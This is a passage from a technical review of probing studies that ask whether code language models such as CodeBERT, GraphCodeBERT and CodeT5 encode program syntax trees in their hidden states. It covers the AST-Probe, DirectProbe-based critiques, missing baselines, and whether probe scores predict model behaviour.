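Suppose the probe predicts (5.0, 4.5, 9.0) where the true heights are (2, 1, 3). The order is right, so the tree is right. But the first predicted height exceeds the second by only 0.5, so that pair adds 0.5 to the loss, and the other two pairs add nothing. Shen and colleagues chose a ranking loss because an ordinary squared error would penalize predictions with different values but the same order.

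The loss is still stricter than the cutting procedure needs. In `a * b + c`, the first gap belongs to the product and the fourth to the ∅ node over `+ c`. Neither node is above the other, so the procedure never compares the two gaps, but the loss requires the first to be larger. Long functions contain many such pairs, and fitting them uses some of the probe's limited capacity.

The second and third terms are the usual losses for classifiers. For the gap labels, with $v_{c_i}$ as the vector of the correct label,

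$$L_c = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp\big((s_{i-1} - s_i) \cdot v_{c_i}\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((s_{i-1} - s_i) \cdot v\big)}$$

and $L_u$ has the same form with $s_i$ in place of the difference. The last term keeps the rows of $B$ at right angles. The matrix $BB^T$ contains the dot products of all pairs of rows, and the term adds up the squared differences between these and the values they should have, which are 1 for a row with itself and 0 for two different rows. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado gave it a high weight, $\lambda = 5$.

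With $k = 128$, the matrix $B$ has 768 × 128 = 98,304 parameters, and each label adds 128 more. The AST-Probe paper does not give the number of labels, but there may be many, because joint labels such as expression_statement-assignment count separately. The probe is still small for a parser. Shen and colleagues' parser, which computes the same kind of output with several recurrent and convolutional layers, has 1,200 units in each direction of each recurrent layer and reached a labelled F1 of 91.8 on the Penn Treebank. The AST-Probe combines information from different tokens only by subtracting neighbours, so any other combining has to happen in the network under test.

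The right-angle condition comes from *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020). Limisiewicz and Mareček split the matrix of the ordinary structural probe into a rotation and a vector that scales each rotated dimension, and showed that the result is mathematically equivalent. They also trained both versions on randomly generated trees, which a probe can fit only by memorising. On these training trees, the rank correlation for distance was 0.242 with the ordinary probe and 0.220 with the split version, and for depth it was 0.206 and 0.136 respectively, so the condition seems to reduce memorisation somewhat. The AST-Probe has the right angles but no scaling vector, so it weights all dimensions of its subspace equally and ignores everything outside it.

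### Scores on Python, JavaScript and Go

For each of the three languages, Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado took 20,000 functions from CodeSearchNet for training, 4,000 for testing and 2,000 for validation. They probed every layer of five trained models with $k = 128$. All five have 768-dimensional hidden states. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were the two models Wan and colleagues had used. For CodeT5, they probed only the encoder, which reads the text, and not the decoder, which writes new text. CodeBERTa is a code model with 6 layers, while the others have 12. RoBERTa is an improved version of BERT trained on English text.

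The two baselines were CodeBERT's input embeddings and a network with the same trained embeddings but random weights in every layer above them.

The score is constituent F1. A constituent is an inner node of the AST, identified by its label and its first and last tokens. The constituents of the `else` branch above are the block, the expression_statement, the assignment and the break_statement. Suppose the probe predicts the block and the expression_statement correctly, labels the assignment as an augmented_assignment (the node for `c += 1`), and leaves out the break_statement. Two of the three predicted constituents are correct, so precision is 2/3. There are four true constituents, so recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57. A constituent with the wrong label counts as a complete miss even if its tokens are right.

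The table gives the F1 of each model's best layer.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go | Best layer in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, input embeddings | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.459 | – |
| The same, with random layers above | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.469 | 10, 11, 11 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.785 | 4, 5, 4 |
| RoBERTa | 0.684 | 0.658 | 0.765 | 5, 8, 5 |
| CodeT5 | 0.702 | 0.671 | 0.779 | 7, 6, 8 |
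| CodeBERT | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.813 | 5, 5, 5 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.755 | 0.720 | 0.822 | 4, 4, 5 |

Every trained model scores far above both baselines. The random layers add almost nothing to the score of the input embeddings, and in JavaScript they lower it slightly. In the English experiments, however, a random recurrent layer helped a good deal. The architecture may explain the difference, since a recurrent layer mixes in mostly nearby words even without training, while random attention probably spreads its weight over the whole text.

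Go has the highest scores because it is easier to parse from the tokens alone, not because the models have learned it better. GraphCodeBERT scores 0.10 higher on Go than on JavaScript, but so does the random network. GraphCodeBERT's gain over the random network is almost the same for both languages, at 0.353 for Go and 0.355 for JavaScript. The gain is larger for Python, at 0.384.

GraphCodeBERT leads CodeBERT by 0.003 in Python, 0.001 in JavaScript and 0.008 in Go. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado don't report how much the scores vary over repeated training runs, and a difference of 0.003 could well be noise. They say they can't firmly conclude which model is better, which is more cautious than Wan and colleagues' reading of a similarly small gap.

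All five models score highest in their middle layers, with a decline towards the last layer. For CodeBERT, the best layer is the fifth in all three languages, the same layer that Wan and colleagues found with the distance probe. The two probes have different targets and different scores, so their agreement makes the result more credible. (In the six-layer CodeBERTa the best layer is the fourth or fifth, so "middle" is a loose description there.)

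To show what the scores mean for a single tree, the paper gives the predictions for this function:

```
def maximum(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b
```

The function's AST has eight inner nodes. The probe on layer 4 of GraphCodeBERT predicted seven, all correct, and missed one of the two blocks. The probe on layer 10 of the random network made several mistakes, including predicting a `dictionary_splat_pattern`, the node for a parameter like `**kwargs`, which the function doesn't have.

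### What a trained network adds

Following Hewitt and Manning, Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado take the gap between the baselines and the models as proof that their probe did not learn to parse by itself. RoBERTa's results make this harder to accept. They describe its training data as English books and Wikipedia, yet the probe parses Python from its hidden states with an F1 of 0.684, which is higher than the score for CodeBERTa, a model trained on code. Depending on the language, RoBERTa achieves 82 to 84 per cent of GraphCodeBERT's improvement over the random network.

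This may be partly because training on English prepares a model for code. English text also has matched brackets and commas between list items, and `if`, `for`, `in`, `not` and `return` are English words. Wikipedia has articles about programming, so RoBERTa's training data probably included some code as well.

The other possibility is that the network supplies information about context and the probe itself learns the grammar of Python. A trained network's hidden states carry a good deal of information about neighbouring tokens, in a form that a linear map can extract. With 20,000 parsed functions, the probe might learn which combinations of neighbours go with which constructs. In any case, the probe must learn the names of the nodes, since none of the models was trained on labels like `if_statement`. One could test this possibility by fitting the AST-Probe to the input embeddings of each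 token and its nearest neighbours, joined into one vector. If that probe scored close to 0.684, RoBERTa's score would be little evidence that the model encodes syntax.

CodeBERT's score of 0.751 does not measure what it learned about Python from code. Its lead over RoBERTa is a better guide. For Python, that lead is 0.067, compared with a lead of 0.380 over the random network. The lead over RoBERTa is still a rough measure, because the two models may reach similar scores by different means.

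In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026) list the AST-Probe among the methods that depend on a trained classifier or transformation. To keep such training from affecting their own results, they group the hidden states into clusters, one or more for each class, and give each new token the class of its nearest cluster.

### Baselines the study lacks

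The input embeddings are a weak baseline for trees. Right-branching trees beat them in the experiments of Wan and colleagues, just as a chain linking adjacent words beat ELMo's input embeddings in English. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado did not test any such rule, so we don't know how much of the improvement from 0.371 to 0.755 a simple rule could achieve.

The AST-Probe's encoding probably strengthens right-branching trees as a baseline. When a node has many children, the second rule splits off the leftmost child, puts the rest into a ∅ node, and repeats, so every long argument list or block becomes a right-branching chain. For `a + b * c`, the true heights (4, 3, 2, 1) are those of a right-branching tree over five tokens. The baseline would also need labels, which could be the most frequent label for each pair of neighbouring tokens in the training data.

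Rules for brackets and keywords are also missing. In `maximum`, the function_definition covers the whole snippet, as it will for most Python functions in the data. The parameter list runs from the opening bracket to the closing one, and each return statement runs from `return` to the next keyword or to the end. These rules find four of the eight constituents with no wrong guesses, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The function is very easy, and the score would be lower on longer ones. The probe on input embeddings cannot apply even these rules, because it receives only two neighbouring tokens at a time and cannot match distant brackets. Diego-Simón and colleagues warn that probes for English may likewise rely on shallow heuristics.

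A network that matches brackets has learned some syntax, but a rule-based baseline would show how much of the score requires more than bracket matching, such as the precedence of `*` over `+`. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado identify the lack of scores for separate constructs as a gap to fill.

For Python there may also be a limit on the score that has nothing to do with the models. Python marks the end of a block by indentation, but line breaks and indentation are not leaves of the trees that the study uses. Without them, `maximum` becomes

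```
def maximum ( a , b ) : if a > b : return a return b
```

and this sequence has two possible trees, with the final `return b` either after the `if` statement or inside it. The paper defines a model's input as a sequence of code tokens and does not say whether the models also received the line breaks. If they did not, some of the Python functions in the test have no single correct tree given the input, and nobody could score 100 per cent on them. JavaScript and Go mark blocks with braces, which are tokens, so they do not have this problem.

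### Does the study prove a syntactic subspace?

The experiments show that a linear probe trained on true trees can rebuild labelled ASTs from 128 dimensions of certain layers much better than from the embeddings or a random network. This is a narrower result than the abstract's claim to prove the existence of a syntactic subspace. With an F1 of 0.755, about a quarter of the constituents are wrong or missing. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado do not report how many trees are entirely correct, and for longer functions there are probably few. "Recovering the whole AST" therefore means that the output has all the parts of an AST, though not all of them are correct.

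The equation that splits each hidden state into a syntactic part and a remainder implies that the remainder holds little or no syntax, but the study did not test this. Testing it would require fitting a second AST-Probe to the 640 dimensions orthogonal to the first subspace, $S$. A score close to 0.371 would mean that syntax is confined to $S$, while a score of 0.6 would mean that $S$ is only one of several places from which a probe can read the tree. The study also did not test whether the network uses $S$ when it predicts a masked token, which would require removing the subspace and measuring the effect.

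### The size of the subspace

To estimate how many dimensions syntax takes up, Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado refitted the probe to the best layer of each model with $k$ = 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 512. For all five models and all three languages, F1 rose with $k$, peaked between 64 and 128, and then fell. They conclude that the models store syntax in 8.3 to 16.7 per cent of their 768 dimensions, and so use few resources for it.

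Hewitt and Manning's curve for English levelled off but did not fall. Their matrix $B$ can shrink any direction, so a probe with 512 rows can always match one with 128 by setting the other rows to zero. The AST-Probe cannot do this because each of its rows has length 1, so each additional dimension enters the distance $\|s_{i-1} - s_i\|^2$ at full weight, whether or not it relates to syntax.

At $k = 768$ the matrix would be square, and a square matrix whose rows have length 1 and stand at right angles is a rotation (or a reflection). Rotations leave distances unchanged:

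$$\|Bh_{i-1} - Bh_i\|^2 = \|h_{i-1} - h_i\|^2$$

The predicted heights would then be the raw distances between hidden states, whatever the value of $B$, and training could not improve them. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado give this explanation for the fall, and add that the full vectors contain much information besides syntax. If so, the fall reflects the constraint on the probe and does not show how large the model's syntactic subspace is.

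For the labels, by contrast, the probe at $k = 768$ is an ordinary linear classifier over all 768 numbers, because the dot product of $Bh_i$ with a label vector equals the dot product of $h_i$ with a rotated label vector. Extra dimensions should not hurt such a classifier much, apart from some overfitting, so the fall probably comes from the distances. With few dimensions, label prediction probably worsens most, because at $k = 8$ the probe must fit all the label vectors into eight dimensions. The peak may be where these two effects balance, in which case a probe with separate matrices for heights and labels would give two different estimates.

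Limisiewicz and Mareček show how much such an estimate depends on the method. They worked with BERT-large, which has 1,024 dimensions, and English dependency trees. Their scaling vector can shrink a dimension to zero, and for tree distance it left 189 dimensions in use, with a rank correlation of 0.842. They then added a penalty on large scaling values and increased it step by step:

| Penalty | Dimensions left | Rank correlation |
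|---|---|---|
| None | 189 | 0.842 |
| Weak | 76 | 0.835 |
| Medium | 21 | 0.784 |
| Strong | 14 | 0.746 |

Accuracy falls gradually in this series, so the number of dimensions needed depends on how much accuracy one is willing to give up. It also depends on what the probe predicts. For the depth of each word, a single dimension still gave a correlation of 0.822. Adding a scaling vector to the AST-Probe would allow the same kind of table for code. If the missing scaling is what makes F1 fall at large $k$, the new probe's F1 should not fall there.

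## Two studies that dispute linear tree distance

The distance probe and the AST-Probe both assume that a linear map can recover syntax from a hidden state. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* and conclude that code models miss many of the relations between keywords and the names around them. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) also reject it in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* and object to measuring syntax by counting tree edges, but they conclude that code models capture syntax well. Their 2024 journal version covers three larger models.

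### Probing without a classifier

Anand and colleagues used DirectProbe, a method that Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, devised for English. Zhou and Srikumar's complaint about ordinary probes was that the score depends on the classifier as well as on the network. On one task with prepositions, repeated training runs of the same classifier differed by up to about 8 points. DirectProbe trains no classifier and examines how the labelled examples lie in space:

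1. Every training example starts as a cluster of its own.
2. The algorithm takes the two closest clusters that have the same label and merges them, unless the convex hull of the merged cluster would overlap the hull of a cluster with another label. (The convex hull of a set of points contains the points and all their weighted averages.)
3. It repeats this until no merge is possible.

To check two clusters $C$ and $C'$ for overlap, it looks for a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that

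$$w \cdot x + b \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } x \in C, \qquad w \cdot x + b \le -1 \ \text{ for all } x \in C'$$

If the clusters exist, a flat boundary separates them. The algorithm therefore ends with one cluster per label when flat boundaries can separate every pair of labels in the training data, and with more clusters when they can't. To measure accuracy, it gives each held-out example the label of the nearest cluster.

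Very few examples can greatly increase the number of clusters. When Zhou and Srikumar clustered words by 17 parts of speech, four of their five models gave exactly 17 clusters. The fifth, RoBERTa-large, gave 1,487, even though a linear classifier fitted 99.97 per cent of its training examples. They note that clusters of one or two points could be treated as noise, but they kept them for simplicity.

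### Keywords and identifiers

Anand and colleagues drew 3,000 Python functions from the CodeSearchNet test set and removed the comments. Each example in their syntax tasks pairs a keyword such as `def`, `if` or `return` with a second token. In one version of each task the second token can be any token, and in the other it is an identifier, a name the programmer chose.

The sibling task asks whether two tokens have the same parent in the AST. It uses 3,000 pairs, half of them siblings, and the input is the two hidden states concatenated. The distance task asks whether the tokens are 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 edges apart. Its input is the difference between the two hidden states, because a Google PAIR result links the squared length of this difference to tree distance. There are 1,300 pairs for each distance, so random guessing would be 20 per cent accurate. In both tasks, four fifths of the pairs are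 used to form the clusters and the rest to test them.

The distances matter because they differ between constructs. In `if var1:` the keyword and the variable are 2 edges apart, and in `if var1 == var2:` they are 3 apart. A function's name is 2 edges from `def`, a parameter is 3, and a parameter with a default value is 4. Anand and colleagues argue that if the hidden states do not separate these distances, the model does not distinguish kinds of identifier or forms of condition.

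The tested models range from PLBART, with 110 million parameters, to CodeGen, with 3.7 billion. The table shows their last-layer accuracies, averaged over the five distances or, for the sibling task, over the two answers.

| Model, last layer | Distance, any token (%) | Distance, identifier (%) | Siblings, identifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 70.6 | 61.0 | 80.5 |
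| CodeT5 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 83.0 |
| CodeT5+ 220M | 65.2 | 66.6 | 83.5 |
| CodeT5+ 770M | 64.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 |
| CodeT5+ 2B | 55.6 | 55.0 | 70.5 |
| CodeGen 3.7B | 56.8 | 61.0 | 80.0 |

Accuracy drops as the distance grows. For GraphCodeBERT and identifiers, it falls from 79 per cent at distance 2 to 49 per cent at distance 6. Anand and colleagues conclude that the hidden states do not contain enough information for the distance task, and that identifiers make it worse.

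The table supports the claim about identifiers for only some models. GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 lose about 10 points when the second token must be an identifier, but CodeT5+ 220M and CodeGen do slightly better with identifiers than with tokens in general, and the other two hardly change. Scores also depend on the layer. CodeBERT's last layer scores 71.2 per cent with any token and 61.6 with identifiers, while its fifth layer, the best for both earlier probes, scores 76.0 and 70.2.

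The 61 per cent figure is hard to interpret because Anand and colleagues report no results for input embeddings or for a network with random weights. The identity of the keyword alone probably narrows down the distance considerably. DirectProbe doesn't prevent this problem, because clusters of training examples can reflect such regularities just as a classifier can learn them.

The scores may also be too low, because DirectProbe measures nearness in the whole space and cannot learn to ignore directions unrelated to syntax. It may therefore miss a small syntactic subspace. In Zhou and Srikumar's tests, DirectProbe was nearly as accurate as the best classifier they could train on some tasks, but not all.

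### Do extra clusters mean a non-linear encoding?

When the second token could be any token, the distance task gave 9 to 13 clusters for five labels in the last layer. Anand and colleagues infer that the models encode syntax non-linearly and that a simple probe is therefore inadequate.

Their own tables are less uniform than this. With identifiers, the last layers of CodeT5+ 770M, CodeT5+ 2B, CodeGen and CodeRL (a version of CodeT5 trained further to write code) gave exactly five clusters. So did layer 5 of CodeBERT and of GraphCodeBERT. In other tasks, some of the extra clusters are single stray examples. On whether a value flows from one variable to another, CodeBERT's last layer gave four clusters for three labels, and the fourth contained one pair out of 3,600. (Five clusters for five labels is not strong evidence for linear encoding either. A space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions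 leaves a great deal of room for flat boundaries, especially in large models.)

When the second token can be anything, though, the clusters are large and the labels do overlap. One likely reason is that the same label, distance 3, covers both a parameter after `def` and an operand after `if`. If a network separates these two constructs well, they will form two clusters with the same label, and the count will go up because the network distinguishes more.

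The other reason is that the structural probe's own hypothesis implies overlap. If squared lengths after the linear map equal tree distances, the difference vectors for distance 3 lie on a sphere, and those for distance 2 lie on a smaller sphere inside it. For example, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) both have squared length 3, but their midpoint, (1, 1, 0), has squared length 2, so it belongs to distance 2 and lies inside the convex hull of distance 3. No flat boundary separates a sphere from one that surrounds it, so the labels would overlap in the syntactic subspace even if the probe's geometry were perfect.

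"Linear" thus has two meanings in this dispute. Hewitt and Manning apply a linear map to the difference vector, then use the squared length of the result to predict tree distance. DirectProbe's cluster count tests whether flat boundaries can separate difference vectors by distance. Hewitt and Manning never claimed that they could, so finding more clusters than labels doesn't count against the structural probe.

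### The attention threshold

Anand and colleagues also re-examined the attention experiments of Wan and colleagues, who had kept only weights above 0.3. In five models, this threshold keeps only 0.08 to 0.22 per cent of the weights.

That figure is less damaging than it sounds, because a token's weights add up to 1 and at most three of them can exceed 0.3. In a function of 100 tokens, any head must therefore have at least 97 per cent of its weights below the threshold. A better argument against 0.3 is that the remaining pairs, though mostly real syntactic relations, are a very small share of the total. Anand and colleagues therefore chose 0.05, the threshold that gave most heads their best F-score. At that threshold, the best head in each layer recovers 30 to 40 per cent of the syntactic relations and about half of the data-flow relations.

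They add that the heads with the highest precision often attend only to the next token, which is nearly always a syntactic relative. This does not apply to Wan and colleagues' count of shared parents, which left out adjacent tokens.

For identifiers, the evidence from attention is an edit distance, the number of links one would have to add or remove to turn a head's graph of strong weights into the graph of true syntactic relations. When the true graph included relations with identifiers, the edit distance per node rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Anand and colleagues infer that attention does not encode these relations. But suppose the head already has a share $p$ of the added relations. Each one it has lowers the edit distance by 1, and each one it lacks raises it by 1, so adding $E$ relations changes the distance by

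$$E\,(1 - 2p)$$

The distance rises whenever $p$ is below one half, so it would also rise for a head that found 40 per cent of every kind of relation and was no worse at identifiers. Reporting recall separately for relations with identifiers would have answered the question directly.

Other evidence suggests that attention is a poor record of program syntax. In *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2022) built CodeSyntax, a set of Python and Java functions annotated with 43 and 39 types of syntactic relation, such as the link from `if` to its `else`. For each type, they chose the attention head that most often gave its highest weight to the right token. On Python, CodeBERT scored 33.1 per cent and the English model RoBERTa 34.5. A rule that picks the token a fixed number of places ahead, chosen separately for each relation type, scored 43.6,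 and adding a keyword rule raised this to 49.4. On English sentences, by contrast, the best model beat the fixed-offset rule by 17.5 points. Many relations in code connect distant tokens, and for some types the average distance is more than 100 tokens. CodeSyntax tests attention, so its results do not contradict those on hidden states, but it includes a simple rule for comparison, which the AST-Probe study lacks.

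### Model size and further training

Anand and colleagues report that models with billions of parameters encode much less about code than models with a few hundred million. The two largest models in the table above do have the lowest scores for distance with any token, but they also differ from the others in design.

CodeGen processes tokens from left to right, so its hidden states for `if` and `var1` are the same in `if var1:` and `if var1 == var2:`. No probe on those two states could get the tree distance between `if` and `var1` right in both cases. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5's encoder also use the tokens that follow.

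The scores for CodeT5+ 2B seem to come from its encoder, which has the architecture of a 350-million-parameter model. Anand and colleagues list the decoder separately. It also works from left to right, and its last layer averaged only 47.0 per cent on distance with any token.

CodeT5+ 220M and CodeT5+ 770M give the cleanest comparison of size because they have the same kind of architecture and training. They score 65.2 and 64.6 per cent for any token, and 66.6 and 63.4 per cent for identifiers, so size seems to make little difference, at least in this range. The larger models' lower scores could come from the left-to-right design, the training data, or the larger number of directions that DirectProbe cannot ignore.

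The evidence on further training is also mixed. On the distance task with identifiers, CodeT5 fell from 61.2 to 53.0 per cent after it was trained to summarise code. CodeRL scored 56.8, against 58.6 for the larger CodeT5 it was trained from. Two years later, Wu and colleagues, from the same research group, repeated the sibling and distance tasks on RoCoder, a transformer, and CodeSSM, a model of similar size that uses convolutions instead of attention. After both were trained to infer the types of variables, CodeSSM lost syntactic information about nearby tokens, but RoCoder's improved considerably. In English, Zhou and Srikumar found that training BERT to classify dependency relations raised the accuracy of the best classifier on that task from 91.5 to 94.8 per cent. Whether fine-tuning removes syntax from the hidden states probably depends on how much syntax the new task needs.

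### Raw distances in CodeBERT

Ma and colleagues object to the distance probe. They argue that distances in a high-dimensional space do not necessarily match distances in a tree, and that the number of edges between two tokens does not necessarily show how closely they are related.

They support their argument about dimensions with a short function that has a condition comparing `a` and `b` and a statement returning `a`. In the AST, the `a` in the condition is 2 edges from `b` and 4 edges from the returned `a`. In CodeBERT, however, that first `a` is closer to the returned `a` (Euclidean distance 65.78) than to `b` (85.45).

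These are distances between raw hidden states, before a structural probe's learned map has discarded whatever is not syntax. In this case that is probably the name itself, since the two tokens that come out close together are the same word. Here is a made-up example, in which the first number of each difference vector stands for the name and the others for the position in the tree:

| Pair | Difference | Squared length | Without the first number |
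|---|---|---|---|
| `a` in the condition, `b` | (9, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 83 | 2 |
| `a` in the condition, returned `a` | (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 |

The raw distances are in the wrong order, as in CodeBERT, but a linear map that drops the first number recovers the tree distances exactly. Ma and colleagues' example is therefore compatible with the probe's hypothesis. Evidence against it would require fitting a probe and showing that the order was still wrong after the map, preferably on more than one function. In their review of related work, they correctly describe the earlier probes as methods that learn a distance or a subspace, but their example leaves out the learning.

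The same reasoning weakens another piece of Anand and colleagues' evidence, because it also starts from raw distances. They plotted hidden states in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep nearby points together, and saw tokens group by type rather than by syntactic relation.

### Does the number of edges measure syntax?

The objection to edge counts does not depend on CodeBERT. In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, the parameter `b` is 4 edges from both the parameter `c` and the word `return` in the last statement. They argue that `b` should be closer to `c` because both are parameters.

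They are right that tree distance does not measure how similar two tokens' roles are. But the structural probe needs it only to describe the shape of the tree. Two equal distances don't prevent this, because the distances to other tokens show that `b` and `c` sit in the same parameter list. Ma and colleagues write that one cannot recover the AST from the distances, which is true of its labels and root but not of its branching.

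The objection is stronger against the rank correlation that Wan and colleagues reported, which measures whether the predicted distances are in the right order. It also applies to Anand and colleagues' distance task, where one label covers unrelated constructs. The number of edges also depends on the parser. For example, an `expression_statement` node above an assignment adds an edge to many paths without changing the grouping. The AST-Probe's encoding avoids most of these problems.

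### Node pairs and token tags

Ma and colleagues replace distance with two tasks that involve no geometry. For node-pair prediction, they divide the AST into small subtrees, each a complete piece of syntax such as a declaration, and predict whether two nodes belong to the same subtree. For token tagging, they predict each token's syntactic role from 36 possibilities in Java and 33 in C and C++. The role comes mainly from the token's parent node, so an opening bracket has one tag in an `if` condition and another in a method call.

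The probe is also more flexible. A trained attention layer combines each node's tokens into one vector, and a small non-linear neural network makes the prediction. The code comes from the Java250 and POJ-104 program collections. The models are CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder, CodeT5 and the larger CodeT5+ 770M, CodeLlama 7B and StarCoder (15 billion parameters). The score is Matthews' correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

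On node pairs, the four smaller models scored above 0.7 in many layers. Their scores were highest in layers 2 to 4 of 12 and then declined gradually. The three larger models also peaked early, in layers 4 and 5, although CodeLlama has 32 layers and StarCoder has 40. The scores of these two rose sharply again in the last layer. GraphCodeBERT was slightly ahead on Java, and CodeT5 led in the middle layers on C and C++.

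Token tagging showed the opposite trend, with scores generally rising with depth and CodeT5 scoring best at around layer 10. The larger models did worse on tagging than the smaller ones, despite having larger hidden states (4,096 numbers in CodeLlama and 6,144 in StarCoder, against 768 in CodeBERT). Ma and colleagues suggest that these larger states hold so much information that syntax is harder to detect. They warn that a low score means only that a probe has more trouble finding the information, not that it is absent. Anand and colleagues interpret similar results as a sign that large models rely on memorised code.

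Ma and colleagues ran no control task with random labels and tested no network with random weights, so it is unclear how much their non-linear probe learned by itself. They did fit the probe to the input embeddings, but they discuss how the layers compare, not how much the network adds. Two nodes in the same declaration are usually close together in the text, which may account for part of the score. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, points out that an external probe's success does not show that the model's own later layers can use the same information.

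Ma and colleagues also claim to reconstruct the AST directly from the hidden states, but they never assemble or score a tree. Their node-pair predictions can group nodes but don't determine how the groups nest. The AST-Probe goes further toward reconstructing the AST.

### Why the results differ

The three studies tested some of the same models, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, but their tests had little in common:

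| | AST-Probe | Anand and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe predicts | Height and label where two tokens meet | Sibling or not; distance from 2 to 6 | Same subtree or not; role of a token |
| Tokens compared | Neighbours | A keyword and a second token | Any two nodes |
| Probe | Linear map to 128 dimensions | Clusters in the full space | Non-linear classifier |
| Score | F1 of labelled constituents | Accuracy for each label | Matthews' correlation |
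| Code | Python, JavaScript, Go | Python | Java, C and C++ |

The scores depend heavily on the choice of examples. Anand and colleagues use equally many pairs at each distance, so the hard cases at distances 5 and 6 make up two fifths of their score. Every constituent counts once in the AST-Probe's F1, so common constructs dominate. A model could handle common constructs well and still fail on many of the pairs that Anand and colleagues selected.

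The conclusions also rest on different standards. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado judge a trained model's score a success by comparing it with a random network's, while Anand and colleagues judge accuracies of 50 to 70 per cent a failure by comparing them with perfect separation. The studies agree on most of what they measured in common. All three found less syntactic structure in the last layer than in earlier ones for most of the smaller models. Anand and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both found a steep loss in the later layers of UniXcoder, where distance accuracy with any token fell from 75.4 per cent in layer 5 to 47.8 per cent in layer 12.

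The claim about keywords and identifiers is the only one that cannot be tested with the AST-Probe results, because constructs were not scored separately. One could test it by fitting a structural probe to the same pairs of tokens, with the input embeddings as a baseline.

### Newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the distance probe, the AST-Probe or Ma and colleagues' tasks on an open-weight code model from 2025 or 2026. Wu and colleagues repeated Anand and colleagues' tasks, but on two small research models.

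The closest study is *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025), which trained a probe to predict AST nodes from the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The lower layers encoded each programming language's syntax most faithfully, an early peak that Ma and colleagues also saw in CodeLlama and StarCoder. The middle layers encoded fine syntactic detail least well but changed least when the same program was written differently. Because the probe predicted node types, it did not test tree distance.

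*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to detect a variable's role, such as adding up a total or holding the best value so far, in five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 9B. The probes ranked a variable with the role above a similar one without it about 91 per cent of the time. Linear probes can therefore still recover properties of programs from larger models, although a variable's role describes its behaviour rather than its place in the syntax tree.

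Their results also depended heavily on where they read the hidden state. They edited programs so that a variable lost its role and checked whether the probe ranked the original above the edited version. In one of the four layers they tested, the probe did so in 50 to 59 per cent of cases when it used the hidden state at the variable, little better than guessing, and in 79 to 92 per cent when it used the one at the end of the statement. Anand and colleagues read CodeGen's hidden states at the keyword and the identifier, before the model had processed the rest of the statement, so they may have underestimated what the model represents a few tokens later.

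## Probe results and the code that models write

The probes described so far measure how well the true syntax trees of code can be recovered from a network's hidden states, but a high score does not show that the trees affect what the network does. Code allows a direct check, because a parser can determine whether any program a model writes is syntactically valid. One could fit a probe to each of many models and test whether those with more recoverable trees write fewer invalid programs. Researchers have made this kind of comparison for English, but apparently not for code.

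### Probe scores and grammar tests in English

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) studied 32 open-weight language models with up to 8 billion parameters, from GPT-2 and RoBERTa to Llama 3.1. They fitted each model with Hewitt and Manning's probe, Limisiewicz and Mareček's version of it, and a third probe that identifies the word each word depends on. They trained the probes on trees that Stanza, an automatic parser, produced for Penn Treebank sentences, so the probes learned Stanza's mistakes along with its correct trees.

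The measure of behaviour was BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical. For example, "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" appears beside the same sentence with "aggravates". A model gets the pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether a model's probe score on the grammatical sentences predicts its BLiMP accuracy:

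| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning's | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Limisiewicz and Mareček's | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means a model with 10 points more correct edges scores about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The adjusted R² of 0.049 means the probe score accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation between models. None of the three slopes is statistically significant.

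BLiMP groups its sets into 13 grammatical phenomena, and the researchers repeated the test for each. Only anaphor agreement, such as the choice between "himself" and "herself", gave a significant result, and only with two of the probes. They distrust even this result because a control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, with an adjusted R² of 0.299. They had trained that probe on a task without syntax, predicting how similar two words are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context.

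They also looked at single sentences. In the example above, the model needs to connect "prints" with "aggravate", so they checked whether the probe had found that edge. For most models, in three of four difficult test sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40 to 60 per cent of the pairs. Unrelated outcomes would agree about as often. For example, if a probe finds the edge 70 per cent of the time and the model gets 60 per cent of the pairs right, they would agree by chance on 54 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4).

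Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing "does not at all predict" performance on such tests, but their comparison between models is too weak to establish this. With only 32 models, which differ in size and design, a slope of 0.133 is compatible with a modest relationship as well as with none. The results for single sentences are more convincing because each comparison is within one model. But they don't show that the models don't use syntax, since a model might represent the edge in a form that the probe misses. The study made no interventions, such as removing the probed subspace, that could settle the question.

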